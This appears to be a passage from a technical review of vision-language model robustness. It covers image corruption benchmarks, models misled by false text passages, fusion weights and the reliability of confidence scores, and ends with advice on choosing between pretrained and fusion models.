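Let $X$ be the picture and question, $\hat Y$ the model's answer and $Y$ the reference answer. Suppose $I(X;\hat Y)$ falls from 2.0 on general questions to 1.0 on medical ones. If $I(X;Y)$ also falls, from 2.2 to 1.2, the EMI, $I(X;\hat Y) - I(X;Y)$, is −0.2 in both cases, and the fall in $I(X;\hat Y)$ reflects the narrower range of medical answers. Oh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of EMI that depends on how far the pictures, questions and answers have shifted. They measure these shifts from the instruction-tuning data, which is used only in the last stage of training. A picture far from that data may still resemble many in the pretraining data.

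### Corrupted images

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 kinds and strengths of image damage to eleven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% of the clean questions correctly. How bad a damaged picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The worst setting for each model, typically a resampling or geometric distortion, lowered it by 26 to 34 points.

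Saxena and colleagues also tested models without the picture, a unimodal baseline that many corruption tests lack. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with the clean picture and 42.0% without it. The worst corruption lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of what the picture had added, so even a badly distorted picture was better than none. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions across academic subjects, the picture added only 7.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, and the worst corruption removed 7.4. A benchmark like this is a weak test of robust vision because the model gets most of its score without the picture.

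Tasks that depend on small details can be more fragile. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), the strongest blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about aircraft types from 89.56% to 61.69%. Guessing would give 50%. Training can help somewhat. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports gains of 1.2 to 2.6 points for a LLaVA model on three benchmarks with moderately damaged pictures.

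Developers should check what damage remains after the model resizes its input. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring full-size pictures had almost no effect on three models that shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, because the shrinking removed most of the blur. The same blur had a clear effect when they applied it after resizing. A model can therefore be robust to slight camera blur and still fail when an object remains blurred after resizing.

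### Text that contradicts the image

Text becomes a second source of evidence when a prompt includes a report, a web page or a retrieved document. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a picture, a question and a passage that supported a wrong answer, and warned in the prompt that the passage might contain errors. The table shows accuracy on everyday photographs (VQAv2) and scanned documents (DocVQA).

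| Model | Photographs, no passage | Photographs, false passage | Documents, no passage | Documents, false passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 87.00% | 84.60% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 85.00% | 73.60% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 90.50% | 57.50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96% | 42.87% | 64.00% | 15.10% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 53.60% | 10.00% |

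Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate of the ten models on both datasets without the passage, but adding the passage lowered its accuracy by about 33 to 35 points. Deng and colleagues call such results "blind faith in text". Fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, false and irrelevant passages reduced the problem.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, give a different explanation. They blurred the picture and scrambled words in the passage independently, and measured each model's preference between the two answers as log-odds $s$. A simple sum predicted it well:

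$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

The evidence terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage alone and the picture alone move the log-odds towards the text's answer. The term $\pi_0$ is the model's preference with neither input, and the $\beta$ weights are fixed for each model and dataset. If $e_T = 3$, $e_V = -2$, $\beta_T = 0.7$, $\beta_V = 1$ and $\pi_0 = 0$, then $s = 0.1$ and the text's answer has a probability of 0.52. If blur halves the picture's evidence, the probability rises to 0.75.

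The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows only the more confident modality did much worse. On RealworldQA, a set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds as much weight as vision, but it usually followed the text because the passages supplied 2.9 times as much evidence. A passage states outright an answer that the model would have to infer from a picture. In these conflicts, the models behave much like late fusion with fixed weights on log-odds, even though they mix the modalities internally. Such fusion gives weak evidence less influence, but it does not protect against a passage that is clear, confident and false.

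A picture can also conflict with the associations a model learned in training. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, where the answer expected from training is "parrot". The eleven open models gave the answer shown in the picture in 64% to 82% of cases. They did so more often when the picture was clearer or the learned association was weaker, but these two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. Degrading the picture also made the expected answer more likely in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so this weakness is not confined to small or old models. It matters most for the rare events that a safety system has to detect.

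### Does stated confidence identify the faulty modality?

A single confidence score for a fused prediction cannot show which input is at fault, and with a pretrained vision-language model it may not even show that the answer is wrong. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) asked Qwen2-VL models to name the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options, with the photographs clean and under 18 kinds and strengths of damage. The models also gave their confidence as a number. The last two columns show how well each kind of confidence ranked errors, where 0.5 is chance.

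| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probability of the answer's words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, compressed to 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The probabilities of the generated words were far more useful than the model's stated confidence, though at 93.5% accuracy there were only six or seven errors per condition to rank. The word probabilities may also fail when images are severely damaged. In a companion study, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the 16-bit 2B model's accuracy fell to 22% on very dark pictures while its stated confidence stayed at 0.87, and the word probabilities scored only 0.62 at ranking errors. *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 60% accuracy for the same model and darkness setting. The two studies used different prompts and scoring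 rules, so the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain.

These studies damaged only the picture and did not try to identify which input was unreliable. *CoMet* (2026) argues that an uncertainty estimate should distinguish between a blurry picture, an ambiguous question, and a question with several valid answers. The method described in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) scores how much the picture reduces the model's uncertainty. A low score could flag an uninformative picture, but would not reveal that a text passage is false.

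Developers can instead run the model three times, with the picture alone, the text alone and both, as Barua and colleagues did. This shows how strong the evidence from each input is. Like evidential discounting, however, it does not identify which input is wrong, because a fluent false passage can produce a very confident answer. If the text comes from an untrusted source, it is safer to send disagreements to a person than to follow the input that gives the more confident answer.

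### Choosing between a pretrained model, fusion and both

A pretrained model alone is a good choice when a camera captures the needed information, the classes are easy to describe in words and recognisable in a picture, and the pictures resemble those on the web. It is also the natural starting point when there are few labelled examples. A few hundred labelled examples from the real setting are enough to detect a failure as large as the one in the kitchens. Developers should repeat this test with current models, since most of the results above come from small open models or old proprietary ones.

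A trained fusion model is better when the answer depends on motion, sound or vibration, or when the pictures are highly specialised. The pretrained models in MMDG-Bench cannot directly process optical flow, raw audio or vibration signals. Training a fusion model also lets developers include known sensor failures and gives them separate encoders to test.

Combining a pretrained image encoder with separate encoders for the other sensors makes sense when the picture resembles the pretraining data but does not contain enough information to determine the answer. The pretrained encoder can supply the picture's features, as in Alam's underwater system. Any fine-tuning should keep the image encoder close to its original weights, because ordinary fine-tuning substantially worsened OpenCLIP's performance on well-aligned pictures. The combined model has to outperform the pretrained model alone as well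 as the usual unimodal baselines.
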